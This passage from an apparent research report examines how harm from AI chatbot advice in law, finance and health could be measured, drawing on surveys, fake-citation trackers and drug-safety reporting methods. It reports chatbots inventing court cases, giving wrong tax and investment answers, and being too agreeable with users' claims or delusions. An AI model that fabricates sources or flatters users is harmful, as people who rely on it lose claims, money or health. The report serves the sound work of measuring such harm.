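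*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) argues that the most direct way to get denominators is for researchers to work with the organisations that run AI systems and use their internal audit data. It also recommends logging near misses, as aviation does through a confidential reporting scheme. Prosecutors can subpoena companies, as several American states did with OpenAI in an investigation into user safety (Associated Press, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*, 2026). Researchers have no such power, so they depend on a company's cooperation or on a law that requires disclosure.

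Companies could give researchers access in several ways, and even the least intrusive would let them answer many questions. Researchers could write the definitions and the analysis, and the company could run the analysis on its own computers and release only the totals. Researchers could then get the same count from OpenAI, Google and Character.AI, which the worked case badly needed. They would still have to trust that each company had run the analysis properly.

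Outside clinicians could also grade a random sample of real conversations with the names removed. If about 10% of responses were undesired, a sample of 3,500 flagged conversations would be enough to estimate the rate to within one percentage point. That estimate would replace the test results, the weakest part of the worked case. Checking for people the software missed would take much longer. In the example with a million users, it misses 300, so a clinician would have to read the conversations of about 3,300 unflagged users to find one.

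Neither arrangement would show what happened after the conversation. Finding that out would still require a panel of people who share their medical records as well as their chats.

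## Legal and financial advice: use, and where harm leaves a record

When someone acts on bad legal or financial advice, the outcome often ends up in an official file. A court dismisses a claim, a tax office sends a penalty notice, or a broker's statement shows a loss. But the people who keep these files seldom ask what the person consulted beforehand, so chatbots rarely appear in them. The best-known exception is a court filing that cites cases that don't exist.

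### People with a legal problem

The most useful survey of legal use comes from JUSTICE, a British legal charity, and the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group. Between December 2025 and January 2026, they surveyed 3,287 people in the UK through Prolific, an online panel. JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* reports that 1,428 of these people had been in a legal dispute in the past two years. Of those, 233 (16.3%) had used a chatbot for "help, information, or advice" about it, which is 7% of everyone surveyed. Among people with a dispute, 26% of those aged 18 to 24 had used a chatbot this way, compared with 10% of those aged 55 to 64.

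The consumer group Which? got a higher figure in September 2025, when 12% of respondents in a survey of 4,189 UK adults said they always or often relied on AI for legal advice. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because people can want legal advice, for instance about a will, without having a dispute. JUSTICE's question is better for measuring exposure because it concerns a real dispute that the person could win or lose.

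Only 6% of the chatbot users in JUSTICE's sample, or about 14 people, had relied on AI alone. Chatbot users drew on 3.7 sources on average, compared with 1.9 for everyone else. Using several sources may protect people from wrong answers, but it also makes harm harder to trace. If a dismissed worker consults ChatGPT, a government website and her brother, and then loses her claim, it is hard to tell which of them misled her. Chatbot users were also less likely to have asked a solicitor (33.9% against 44.6%). Some may have used the chatbot instead of a solicitor, while others may not have been able to afford one anyway.

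Seventy-seven people shared their conversations. Several wanted a chatbot to check their solicitor's work, and one asked whether it agreed that they had a medical negligence claim. A chatbot that agrees too readily could encourage a hopeless claim or turn a client against a competent lawyer. The survey gives a decent estimate of use but doesn't estimate harm, because JUSTICE has left it to follow-up interviews and later research to find out whether people acted on the answers and how their disputes ended.

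Some of the answers people get are risky. When Which? asked what to do about a builder who does a bad job, Gemini's advice was to withhold payment, which could put the customer in breach of contract. That test also took place in September 2025, and Google has since replaced the model.

### Fabricated cases in court

A language model can invent a court case with a plausible name and citation. In 2023 a judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. In April 2025 Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, began collecting similar decisions from around the world. Charlotin includes decisions in which the court found or implied that a party had relied on material fabricated by AI, and some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed.

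*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the researcher had found 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). In June, about 60% of 1,058 US cases involved people representing themselves and 40% involved lawyers, according to *Handling Hallucinations* (UNC Law Library, 2026).

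The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate British collection, which reached 100 entries in October. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, provisionally attributes 64% of the entries to people without a lawyer and 18% to lawyers. The rest are mixed or unclear. He includes suspected and disputed cases, and warns that an entry doesn't establish that anyone used AI.

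Courts treat most self-represented people leniently. Of the 50 latest decisions in Charlotin's database in late January 2026, 28 involved people without a lawyer. Sixteen of them received a warning, and the database lists no sanction for another five. One had to pay $500, another 3,000 Israeli shekels, and a third the other side's costs. In the remaining four cases, one court struck out the filings, one ignored the arguments, one demanded an explanation, and one judge recommended dismissing the claim permanently.

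These sanctions are a poor measure of harm. In one of the 28 cases, *Suday v. Suday*, a Texas appeals court found that nearly all the case law in the appellant's supplemental brief appeared fictitious. It considered the merits anyway and issued a caution. If the appeal would have failed even with real citations, the invented ones did little damage. But a litigant who receives only a warning may have lost a good argument because she cited nothing real to support it. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, quoted in Willison (2025), argues that AI tools have damaged the cases of many self-represented people. That is probably true for some of them, but to find out how many, a lawyer would have to reread each case and judge whether it could have been won.

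Other people can be harmed too. An opponent may have to pay a lawyer to search for cases that don't exist, and the judge has less time for other people's hearings.

### Why the count is falling

The database grew quickly at first. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reported 712 decisions, about 90% of them from 2025. In 2026 the quarterly count fell from 462 to 435 and then to 376. Charlotin had logged 117 for the fourth quarter by 23 November, a pace that would give about 200 by the end of December.

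He largely credits better models, and he thinks there aren't that many cases, all things considered. Better models are a plausible explanation, since a chatbot that searches the web can check whether a case exists. But the count also depends on use and reporting, and judges who have seen many invented citations may ignore new ones. The count for the latest quarter will also rise as Charlotin finds more decisions.

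AI legal advice could still cause harm if models stopped inventing cases. Hicks describes tests by Harvey, a legal AI company, in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped strong arguments or relied on decisions that higher courts had set aside. A judge can quickly look up a citation but is unlikely to notice that a tenant left out a stronger argument.

Bad legal theories can also do harm. In *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain* (Lee, 2026), lawyers for mortgage companies report a wave of lawsuits from people representing themselves, with debunked arguments and invented citations. These lawyers represent the other side, so they have reason to call an argument debunked. Still, a homeowner who spends months on a theory that courts have repeatedly rejected may miss the chance to negotiate a repayment plan.

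### Losses that no judge writes about

Suppose the tenant whose chatbot told her she had ten days to respond to an eviction notice actually had five. She replies on the eighth day, after the landlord has already won by default. The court file records that she missed the deadline but not why, and no judge writes a decision that Charlotin could find.

A bad settlement leaves even less of a record. If a chatbot tells a dismissed worker that his claim is worth £2,000 when a tribunal would probably have awarded £10,000, he may accept his employer's offer of £2,500 and be pleased with it, and the agreement is usually confidential. Someone who drops a good claim because a chatbot called it hopeless leaves no file.

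The mix of courts in Lee's collection depends heavily on which courts publish their judgments. Employment Tribunals account for 24 of his 100 entries and the County Court for only five, although people and companies brought 415,807 County Court claims in the last quarter of 2025, according to JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026). Employment Tribunals publish their judgments online, but most County Court claims end without a published judgment, so the small County Court figure is not evidence that AI advice causes little trouble there.

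County Court claims rose by 30% between the end of 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, and the end of 2025. JUSTICE warns that this is only a correlation, partly because the courts were still recovering from the pandemic. Even if chatbots caused some of the increase, more claims could mean that people were enforcing rights they had not enforced before.

Researchers could find some of the hidden losses by randomly sampling people who missed a court deadline and asking what they had consulted. A legal adviser could then check the deadline and judge whether the person would have had a case.

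Occasionally a dispute is about the chatbot's advice itself. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused to pay because its policy required people to apply before travelling. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered it to pay him about C$650 in damages. Moffatt had a screenshot of the answer, the loss was easy to calculate, and the airline was responsible for its own website. A tenant who missed a deadline because of ChatGPT's advice would have a harder time suing OpenAI, because the company never undertook to represent her and tells users in its terms not to rely on ChatGPT in place of a professional. Charlotin's database tracks fabricated material that people put before a court, so it isn't designed to find disputes like these.

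### Who asks about money, and who says they lost

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in Britain, commissioned a survey of 5,026 bank customers for *The Mills Review*, its review of AI in retail finance. The review reports that 92% of them did at least one personal finance task, such as budgeting or investing, and that 16% of those, or about 15% of all customers surveyed, used AI to help. Use was highest among people reviewing investments (20%), managing debt (17%) or planning their tax (16%), tasks in which a mistake can be expensive.

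STRAT7's *How AI is changing financial customer behaviour* (2026) reports a far higher figure: 55% of UK adults use AI platforms for financial questions. STRAT7 is a commercial research firm that advises brands on reaching these customers. As in the health surveys, the broader wording probably explains some of the gap.

A smaller FCA survey covered 666 people aged 18 to 40 who invest or are considering it. According to the FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, 38% thought it was fine to base an investment decision solely on AI output. This figure measures opinion, and some of them may never have made a decision that way.

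| Survey | Dates | People | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCA, Mills Review | 21–29 April 2026 | 5,026 UK bank customers | Uses AI for personal finance tasks | 16% of those who do any such task |
| FCA, young investors | 24 July 2026 | 666 UK adults aged 18–40 | Thinks it fine to invest on AI output alone | 38% |
| Which? | 10–14 September 2025 | 4,189 UK adults | Relies on AI for financial advice | 17% |
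| STRAT7 (commercial) | April 2026 | UK adults | Uses AI platforms for financial questions | 55% |

STRAT7 also asked how much people had invested because of an AI answer. Among the 40% of its AI users who had sought investment guidance, the average was £2,350. If that average covered everyone who had sought guidance, the national total would be roughly £28 billion, which seems far too high. The average may cover only those who went on to invest, and a few people who invested large sums could have raised it.

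In a 2025 Pearl.com survey of 2,000 American adults, 19% said they had lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice, according to PBS News' *When managing your money, take a chatbot’s ‘confidence’ with a grain of* (2026). Pearl.com is a professional services platform, so it benefits if people distrust chatbots.

The figure is hard to believe. If Americans used AI for their finances at the rate the FCA found in Britain, more people would have lost money than had used it. Even if half of Americans used it, nearly two in five users would have lost more than $100. Some respondents were probably thinking of shares that had fallen since they bought them. A survey that asks about losses also needs to ask about gains.

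People who have a professional to consult may not be much safer. *Clients with advisors more likely to act on unchecked AI answers* (Almazora, 2026) reports a study in which investors who already paid for advice were the most likely to act on a chatbot's answer without checking it. Evergreen.ai, which ran the study, makes an app for AI financial advice, so like Pearl.com it has a commercial interest in the subject. If the finding holds up, researchers shouldn't assume that an adviser will catch a chatbot's mistakes.

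### How often the answers are wrong

The largest recent audit of financial answers comes from Saturn, a British company that sells AI to financial advice firms. Saturn asked 18 models 121 questions about subjects such as pensions, mortgages and inheritance tax, five times each. An answer passed only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. Randall (2026), in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*, reports that the 17 current models failed 57% of the time. The failure rate was 46% on the easiest questions and 88% on the hardest.

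Most of those failures were omissions. Incomplete answers made up 37.1% of them, and missing figures, limits or deadlines another 18.4%. Invented rules and out-of-date guidance together made up 8.4%, or about five in every 100 answers. Leaving out a deadline can do as much harm as inventing a rule, so five in 100 underestimates the dangerous answers, but the overall failure rate of 57 in 100 surely overestimates them. A human adviser might also fail an all-or-nothing test quite often, and Randall gives no human score for comparison.

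Free models failed 63% of the time and paid ones 49%. The best model, Claude Opus 5, failed 39% of the time. People who can't afford an adviser are also less likely to pay for a better model, so they are more likely to get wrong answers, and they are less able to absorb a loss.

Which? ran a smaller test of five free tools in 2026, using 15 common money questions. Its researchers marked each answer out of 20 on accuracy and four other criteria. Average accuracy marks ranged from 58% for ChatGPT and Perplexity to 67% for Gemini. These marks measure quality, so 58% doesn't mean that 42% of answers were wrong. Google objected, correctly, that 15 questions are not a representative sample, though Which? chose them from search trends. The individual errors are more informative than the averages. For example, Copilot and Google's AI Overviews quoted capital gains tax rates that had not applied since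 October 2024.

### A tax penalty two years later

The British government launched a chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, in May 2026. It answers only from official guidance and was about 90% accurate in the government's tests. When the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group asked whether giving a house to a sister would lead to capital gains tax, the chatbot answered that no tax would arise, according to Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026). The law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so the giver may owe tax on a gain they never received in cash.

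Suppose a woman gets that answer in September 2026 and gives her sister a rental flat. She bought it for £150,000 and it is now worth £230,000, so her gain is £80,000. After the £3,000 annual exemption, tax at 24% comes to £18,480. She doesn't report it, and the tax authority, HMRC, writes to her in September 2028. With an illustrative penalty of 15% of the tax (£2,772) and simple interest of 7% a year (£2,587), she owes £23,839 in total.

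The harm depends on what she would have done without the chatbot.

| Without the chatbot, she would have | Harm from the answer |
|---|---|
| Given away the flat and paid the tax on time | £5,359 in penalty and interest |
| Kept the flat once she learned about the tax | Up to £23,839 |
| Given away the flat without asking anyone | None |

In the first case she owed the £18,480 anyway, and any interest she earned on it before paying it would reduce her loss. In the second, she might have paid some of the tax later, when she sold the flat. HMRC's file would look the same in all three cases, with the undeclared gain, the tax, the penalty and perhaps a judgement that she had been careless.

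According to Which?, GOV.UK Chat saves a user's history for 90 days and the government keeps logs for 12 months, so the last copy of her conversation would be deleted a year before the letter arrived. If she had asked ChatGPT instead, the conversation might still be in her account, provided she hadn't deleted it.

She could argue that the government's own chatbot misled her. HMRC may have to stand by its incorrect advice if it was reasonable to rely on it and enforcing the law would be so unfair as to be an abuse of power. HMRC considers whether the advice was clear and unconditional, whether it directly influenced the taxpayer, and whether she would be left worse off. Anyone investigating harm from AI advice could sensibly ask the same questions. But Which? thinks such an argument would probably fail, because the app repeatedly tells users to check the official guidance. A ChatGPT user couldn't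 make the argument, because HMRC never gave her the advice.

The delay also distorts rates. If penalties came two years after the advice and the number of people asking chatbots about tax doubled every year, dividing the penalties of 2028 by the users of 2028 would make the risk look a quarter of its true size. The correct rate would divide those penalties by the users of 2026, but by the time anyone could calculate it, the government would probably have replaced the model.

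### Complaints with nobody to answer them

A person who gets bad advice from a regulated financial adviser can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order the firm to pay compensation. General-purpose chatbots are outside the FCA's rules, so someone who follows ChatGPT's advice does not have this option. Only 40% of consumers in the Mills Review survey knew this, and 32% of the young investors wrongly expected compensation from the ombudsman or the official compensation scheme.

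This gap in protection also leaves a gap in the data, because the ombudsman publishes its complaint figures by firm and by product. If a man loses money on a fund that a chatbot recommended, he can complain only about the firm that sold it to him, and the figures will count his case against that firm. The chatbot would appear in the file only if he mentioned it or the complaint form included a question about it. Lawyers' clients have a similar complaints process, but the Legal Services Board's *AI tools show real promise to increase access to legal services* warns that people who use an AI legal tool directly may have none.

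In their responses to the Mills Review, consumer advisers and advocacy groups reported multiple cases of people making poor financial decisions because of inaccurate or incomplete AI answers. The review's summary doesn't give a number, so these reports are evidence that harm happens but not of how often.

Within three to six months of the Mills Review's publication in July, the FCA planned to review which activities it regulates, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*. If the FCA decided to regulate chatbots that give personalised financial help, and the ombudsman could then hear complaints about them, OpenAI and its competitors would start to appear in the complaint figures.

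### Whether a loss shows that the advice was bad

A chatbot's investment advice seems easy to judge by whether it made or lost money, because every account has a balance.

A single investor's balance doesn't show whether the advice they followed was sound. Suppose a chatbot tells a retired man to put all his savings into one technology company, and the shares rise by 40%. He is richer, but the advice was reckless because he couldn't have recovered from a collapse. A 30-year-old who puts a small part of her pay into a broad index fund may lose 15% in the first year, although the advice was sound for someone who won't need the money for decades. A commentator in Financial Planning Today's *FCA finds young investors put their trust in AI* points out that whether an investment suits someone depends on their objectives, time horizon, appetite for risk and capacity for loss.

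A loss is not necessarily a harm either. If a woman invests £2,350 on a chatbot's suggestion and the investment falls by 10%, she has lost £235. If she would otherwise have bought a fund that fell by 15%, the chatbot saved her £117.50. She could still truthfully tell Pearl.com that she had lost more than $100 by following the chatbot's advice.

Chance also makes bad advice hard to detect for a long time. Suppose a chatbot's suggestions earn an average of two percentage points a year less than an index fund, and the difference varies by chance with a standard deviation of 15 points. An investor who follows them will still beat the fund in about 45% of years.

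Average results across many investors are much more informative. With 10,000 people whose luck was independent, a two-point shortfall would be obvious within a year. But if the chatbot had recommended similar shares to all of them, their luck wouldn't be independent. If they all held the same five companies, for example, their results would provide little more evidence than one person's. Researchers would need results from several years and a record of what each person would have bought instead.

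Some financial losses are better evidence because they don't depend on how the market moves. In its 2025 test, Which? asked chatbots how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for ISAs, which are tax-free savings accounts. The allowance was only £20,000, but ChatGPT and Copilot missed the mistake and gave advice that could have led someone to break the rules. ChatGPT and Perplexity also listed companies that charge high fees for tax refunds alongside the free government service, and anyone who used one of those companies would pay for something they could get for free. An auditor can tell that this advice is bad as soon as the chatbot gives it.

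### Health, law and money compared

| | Health | Law | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| How soon harm appears | Hours to months, sometimes longer | Days for a missed deadline, months or years for a lost case | Days for a needless fee, years for a tax penalty, decades for a pension |
| Who sees it | Doctors, relatives, poison centres | Judges and opponents, or nobody if the person gives up | Tax offices, banks, often only the person |
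| Whether anyone can reverse it | Often only in part, and never after a death | Sometimes, by a corrected filing or an appeal | Usually, if someone pays, but seldom for lost years of saving |
| Whether a record names the chatbot | Only if the patient says so and staff write it down | Mainly when a judge notices invented material | Rarely, unless the person mentions it in a complaint or appeal |

Courts name AI more often than hospitals or tax offices do because a citation to an invented case is visible on the page and suggests that AI was used, though a careless person can also get a citation wrong without it. A bromide level in the blood proves that a man took bromide, but not that ChatGPT was involved.

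Financial loss is the easiest harm to measure once someone has found it, and in principle the easiest to repair. A refund with interest can put a taxpayer roughly where she would have been. Legal harm can be harder to repair. A court may set aside a default judgment if the tenant applies quickly and has a good reason for missing the deadline, but by then she may have moved out and the landlord may have let the flat to somebody else.

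## Pharmacovigilance: how drug safety reporting works and what carries over to AI

*Pharmacovigilance* is the system for detecting, assessing and preventing harm from medicines after they go on sale. For more than 60 years it has collected reports of suspected harm from doctors and the public, and some of these have led to warnings and withdrawals. People who want to track harm from AI therefore often use it as a starting point, but it depends on features of medicines that AI advice may not share.

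### After thalidomide

A West German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and doctors in dozens of countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. More than 10,000 babies were born with severe defects, many with short or missing limbs. In December 1961 William McBride, an Australian obstetrician, described his cases in a letter to *The Lancet* and asked whether other doctors had seen any. He wrote to a journal because there was no official system for collecting reports of suspected side effects.

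*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, recounts how a disaster changed American drug law. More than 100 people died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, which its maker had sold without any safety tests, and in 1938 Congress required manufacturers to provide evidence of safety before sale. Amendments in 1962 made companies report adverse reactions to the FDA. Britain set up its Yellow Card scheme in 1964, and the World Health Organization began pooling reports from ten countries in 1968.

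### From one fall to a changed label

Suppose a pharmacist learns that a 70-year-old man fainted and broke his hip two days after starting a new prostate drug. EMA's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025) lists what a valid report must contain. (The EMA is the European Medicines Agency, and the guideline took effect in the European Union in March 2026.) The four elements are:

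1. an identifiable patient
2. an identifiable reporter
3. a suspect product
4. an adverse event, or another reportable observation such as an overdose

"Identifiable" means only that a specific person exists, so the man's age is enough. A message that "twenty patients fainted" does not count as a case until someone supplies details that distinguish the patients.

Pharmacists, patients and relatives can report an event without proving that a drug caused it. Under the rules, an unprompted report counts as a suspicion that the drug caused the event, even if the reporter doesn't mention the cause.

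A manufacturer that hears about the case from the pharmacist must pass the report to regulators within 15 days if the event is both serious and unexpected. Serious events include deaths, hospital stays, lasting disabilities and birth defects. An event is unexpected if the drug's label doesn't mention it. The man went to hospital and the label doesn't mention fainting, so his case meets both conditions.

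Staff then code the event. The FDA uses the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA), in which "fainted" and "fainting" both become "syncope", so that a computer counts them as the same type of event. Staff also look for duplicates, because the man's surgeon and his daughter may have reported the same fall.

Next, the regulator pools the reports. The pharmacist may never see another such case, but a national database might contain 30. The FDA used to process about 6 million reports a year in seven databases, which cost about $37 million a year to run. On 11 March 2026 it launched a single replacement, the Adverse Event Monitoring System. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) notes that device makers' reporting requirements did not change.

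Software searches the pooled reports for unusual patterns. When it finds one, assessors read the individual cases, judge how likely it is that the drug caused the harm, and check trials and published research. If the evidence is strong enough, the regulator can add a warning to the label, restrict who may take the drug, or withdraw it.

### Disproportionality

A regulator often doesn't know how many people have taken a drug, so it can't calculate the number of reports per user. It can instead check whether a reaction such as fainting makes up an unusually large share of the reports about that drug.

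| | Reports of fainting | Other reports | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| New prostate drug | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Fainting accounts for 3% of the reports about the new drug and 1% of those about other drugs. The *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR) divides the first share by the second:

PRR = (30 ÷ 1,000) ÷ (100 ÷ 10,000) = 0.03 ÷ 0.01 = 3

A widely used rule counts this as a signal if there are at least three reports, the PRR is at least 2, and the chi-squared statistic, which measures how far the counts depart from what chance would produce, is at least 4. Here the chi-squared statistic is about 30. A validation study in the EMA catalogue instead required three reports and a 95% confidence interval entirely above 1. The interval here runs from 2.0 to 4.5, so the drug meets both rules.

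Most signals don't reveal new drug reactions. In the late 1990s, the first rule produced 481 signals for 15 new drugs in Britain. About 70% were known reactions, 13% were probably due to the patients' illnesses, and 17% needed further investigation.

The PRR doesn't measure risk, because it doesn't account for how many people took the drug. A PRR of 3 therefore doesn't mean that the drug triples the chance of fainting. The 30 reports would amount to one report per 100,000 users if 3 million people took the drug, and one per 100 users if 3,000 people took it, but the PRR would be 3 in both cases.

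It can also change while the number of people who faint stays the same.

| What happens | Fainting reports | All reports on the drug | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 30 | 1,000 | 3 |
| News about fainting brings in 60 more reports of it | 90 | 1,060 | 8.5 |
| News about rashes brings in 2,000 reports of rashes | 30 | 3,000 | 1 |
| People report half as many events of every kind | 15 | 500 | 3 |

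The last row shows why regulators find the ratio useful despite its faults. Missing reports cancel out if people underreport all events to the same degree, but not if they report some events much more readily than others.

*The reporting odds ratio and its advantages over the proportional reporting ratio* (Rothman, Lanes and Sacks, 2004) proposed using odds instead of shares, which treats the database more like a case-control study. In this example the odds ratio is 3.06, almost the same as the PRR. Neither calculation can recover unreported cases.

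### Missing reports and sudden surges

Most adverse drug reactions go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a systematic review that put the unreported share as high as 94%. It also describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin detaches. Canada had 674 episodes in six years, and its reporting programme received reports of only 4% of them. If doctors rarely report such an obvious injury, they will probably report a far smaller share of heart attacks that happen long after a chatbot's advice and might be related to it.

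Reporting rates can differ between types of reaction, so multiplying every count by 20 would not reliably correct for under-reporting. At one Australian centre, staff had reported 71.6% of 81 severe skin reactions to drugs, but fewer than half of 80 cases of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* cites a 2006 estimate that people report 5% to 10% of reactions, but treats the true extent of under-reporting as unknown.

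To measure underreporting for one product, researchers need a second source of data. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) compared the rate of spontaneously reported reactions with the rate found in an active study, both per 10,000 daily doses. The researchers worked for the pharmaceutical company Laboratorios Sophia, which could count the doses it had sold.

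Publicity has the opposite effect. The EMA guideline uses the term *stimulated reporting* for the extra reports that follow a news story, a lawsuit or an official warning. In New Zealand, for example, the authorities had received 14 reports about the thyroid drug Eltroxin in about 30 years. Its maker changed the tablet's inactive ingredients in 2007, and journalists began covering patients' complaints the following year. The authorities received more than 1,400 reports within 18 months, although the active ingredient was the same. Some patients may have reacted to the new tablet, but the new ingredients are unlikely to explain a hundredfold increase in reports.

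Rule changes can also increase the number of reports. According to the German study, the growth in reports to the EU's database seems to have come mainly from non-serious reactions that members of the public reported after the law changed in 2012.

### Sentinel

Spontaneous reports can suggest that a drug causes harm, but they don't show how often. In 2007 Congress told the FDA to build an active system as well, which became Sentinel. Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025) explains that insurers and other partners convert their records to a common format but keep them on their own computers. The centre sends every partner the same program to run, then combines the summary results they return. The FDA can therefore study millions of patients without collecting their individual records in one place.

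The Sentinel network is collecting new data on about 138.7 million people, according to the Sentinel Initiative's *What's Happening with Sentinel*. Most of the data are insurance claims, which show when a patient collected a prescription and when a hospital later billed for treating that patient.

In one case, the FDA found a published report of an infant who developed dangerously low blood sugar while taking nadolol, a beta-blocker, for a common type of birthmark. One report couldn't show whether other children were at risk, so the FDA used Sentinel to find out how many children took beta-blockers, why they took them and how often low blood sugar followed. After weighing this with other evidence, it approved new warnings on beta-blocker labels.

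Such changes are uncommon. In its *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2025), the FDA counted 784 completed analyses since 2016, and 12 labelling changes and one product withdrawal to which Sentinel had contributed. Many analyses were useful in other ways, by reassuring the FDA or describing how people used a drug.

The FDA can't answer every question about drugs with Sentinel either. A presentation by the Sentinel System (2024) reported that the FDA had judged Sentinel's main analysis system insufficient for 197 of 330 safety concerns between 2016 and 2021, often because insurance claims lack clinical detail. A claim may show that a man had a heart attack but not how long he waited before calling an ambulance. The FDA has since linked claims to fuller medical records for more than 25 million people.

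For chatbot advice, the larger gap is in data on exposure. An insurer knows that a patient collected nadolol because it paid for the drug, but asking ChatGPT about chest pain generates no insurance claim. Sentinel may therefore hold the records of many people harmed by chatbot advice, with no way to tell them apart from other patients. To identify them, researchers would have to link those records to conversations that users had agreed to share.

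### Which product, and how much of it

Drug surveillance assumes that a product is stable and identifiable. Every tablet in a packet contains the same dose, and a batch number shows where it came from. ChatGPT is the name for a series of models, and its answers also depend on the user's wording, earlier messages, any connected records and chance. *Future of ChatGPT in Pharmacovigilance* (Wang, Ding and Luo, 2023) reports that in March 2023 ChatGPT correctly listed the side effects of the diuretic Lasix when given the brand name, but confused the drug with an antibiotic when given its chemical name. That model is no longer available, which is part of the difficulty of applying drug surveillance methods to AI.

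Reports about a drug can accumulate for years because the drug stays the same. Suppose one version of a chatbot gives bad advice that injures 40 people in four months, and people report 5% of the injuries. The regulator receives two reports, one short of the usual minimum for a signal, before the company replaces that version. The regulator could combine them with reports about the next version, but if the company has fixed the fault, the added reports will hide the signal.

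Because AI answers are personalised, two people with the same symptoms may get opposite advice from the same version on the same day, so investigators need the conversation as well as the version number to identify what advice a patient received. Companies could solve most of this problem by recording the exact version and settings with every conversation, letting users attach the conversation to a report, and keeping withdrawn versions available for testing. Regulators can monitor the flu vaccine even though manufacturers change it in most years, because they know which vaccine people received.

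The system also assumes that someone can date and measure exposure. Exposure to a chatbot is easier to date than exposure to a medicine, because a chat log shows to the second when an answer appeared, while a pharmacy record shows when a patient collected tablets but not whether she took them. Dating is harder when harm develops slowly. If a man talked to a chatbot every night for five months before becoming delusional, it isn't obvious when the relevant exposure began. Investigators could date it from the first message in which he expressed the delusional belief, or from the first reply that agreed with it, as long as they applied the same rule to every case.

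Exposure to AI advice is harder to measure than exposure to a drug because advice has no standard dose. Drug researchers can estimate daily doses from sales figures. The nearest equivalent for AI advice is a count of people who asked a particular kind of question, which only the chatbot companies can produce.

### Who would suspect the chatbot

A report begins when someone suspects a cause, and the comparison with medicines is weakest at this step. McBride could suspect thalidomide because he had prescribed it. A hospital doctor usually has a list of the patient's medicines, and each medicine's label lists its known side effects. A cardiologist whose patient arrives six hours late has no record of what the patient read before coming in. The patient may not blame the chatbot either, if its answer seemed sensible at the time.

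Spontaneous reporting of drug harms works best for unusual injuries. A few doctors noticed the increase in babies with missing limbs caused by thalidomide because such cases were rare. Heart attacks are common, so extra cases are harder to notice. The painkiller Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks, and its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 after a placebo-controlled trial found the increased risk. Much of the harm from chatbots is likely to be an increase in problems that are already common, which would be hard to detect from individual reports.

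A standard triage question about AI advice and a "report harm" button inside the chatbot would both help. However, some people would use the button to report correct answers they disliked, and people who never realised that an answer was wrong wouldn't use it. Neither measure would reveal a small rise in late heart attacks without a comparison group.

### Coding, legal duties and comparisons

MedDRA already has codes for many outcomes of bad health advice, such as a heart attack or an overdose, but it wasn't designed to describe what was wrong with a chatbot's answer. A report would need a second code for the fault, such as a wrong dose, a missing warning or false reassurance. The FDA similarly codes both medication errors and the injuries that follow them. Reports on legal and financial advice would also need codes for outcomes, such as a missed deadline or a tax penalty.

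Coders will disagree about some cases. When raters read accounts of chatbot harm for the Human Line Project study, they agreed only moderately about delusions. Clearer definitions and a copy of the conversation would help, but "too agreeable" will always be harder to code than "ten times the correct dose".

Drug makers also have a legal duty to collect and pass on reports. The equivalent duty for device makers doesn't cover general-purpose chatbots. A legislature could create a similar duty for chatbot makers, and the EMA guideline suggests how demanding it might be. Drug companies must regularly screen the websites and apps they control for reports of harm, and the 15-day reporting period starts as soon as someone posts enough information for a valid report.

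If that rule applied to a chatbot company, it would cover the company's own conversations with users. If a user typed, "I'm 54, I stopped my tablets as you suggested, and now I'm in hospital," the message might contain all four elements. The user's age would identify a patient under the rule, although an account name alone would not. If one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's 300 million weekly health users sent such a message, OpenAI would have about 3,000 possible cases a week, or 156,000 a year. Handling them would be a lot of work, but the FDA already handles nearly 40 times as many reports.

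The stronger objection is privacy. People tell chatbots things they would never post on a drug company's website, and some would stop if they thought an employee might forward the conversation to a regulator. The AI company could remove names and ask for permission before sending the full text, but it would then lose some of the most serious cases, including those in which the user had died.

Finally, disproportionality analysis depends on comparing a product with others. A drug database contains thousands of medicines with different effects, whereas a few chatbots with similar faults would dominate a database of AI advice. Suppose delayed care accounts for 300 of 10,000 reports about ChatGPT and 30 of 1,000 about its competitors. Both shares are 3%, so the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is 1 and gives no signal, even though all of the chatbots might be telling people with chest pain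 to wait.

Differences in use could also produce false signals. A companion app would probably receive a larger share of reports about emotional harm than a general chatbot, even if both gave the same answers, because lonely people use it more. Comparing two versions of the same chatbot would reduce this problem if both had similar users. To find a fault that all chatbots share, analysts would need similar reports about other sources of advice, such as search engines and nurse telephone lines, or a study that includes people who didn't use AI.

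### Devices, aircraft and toasters

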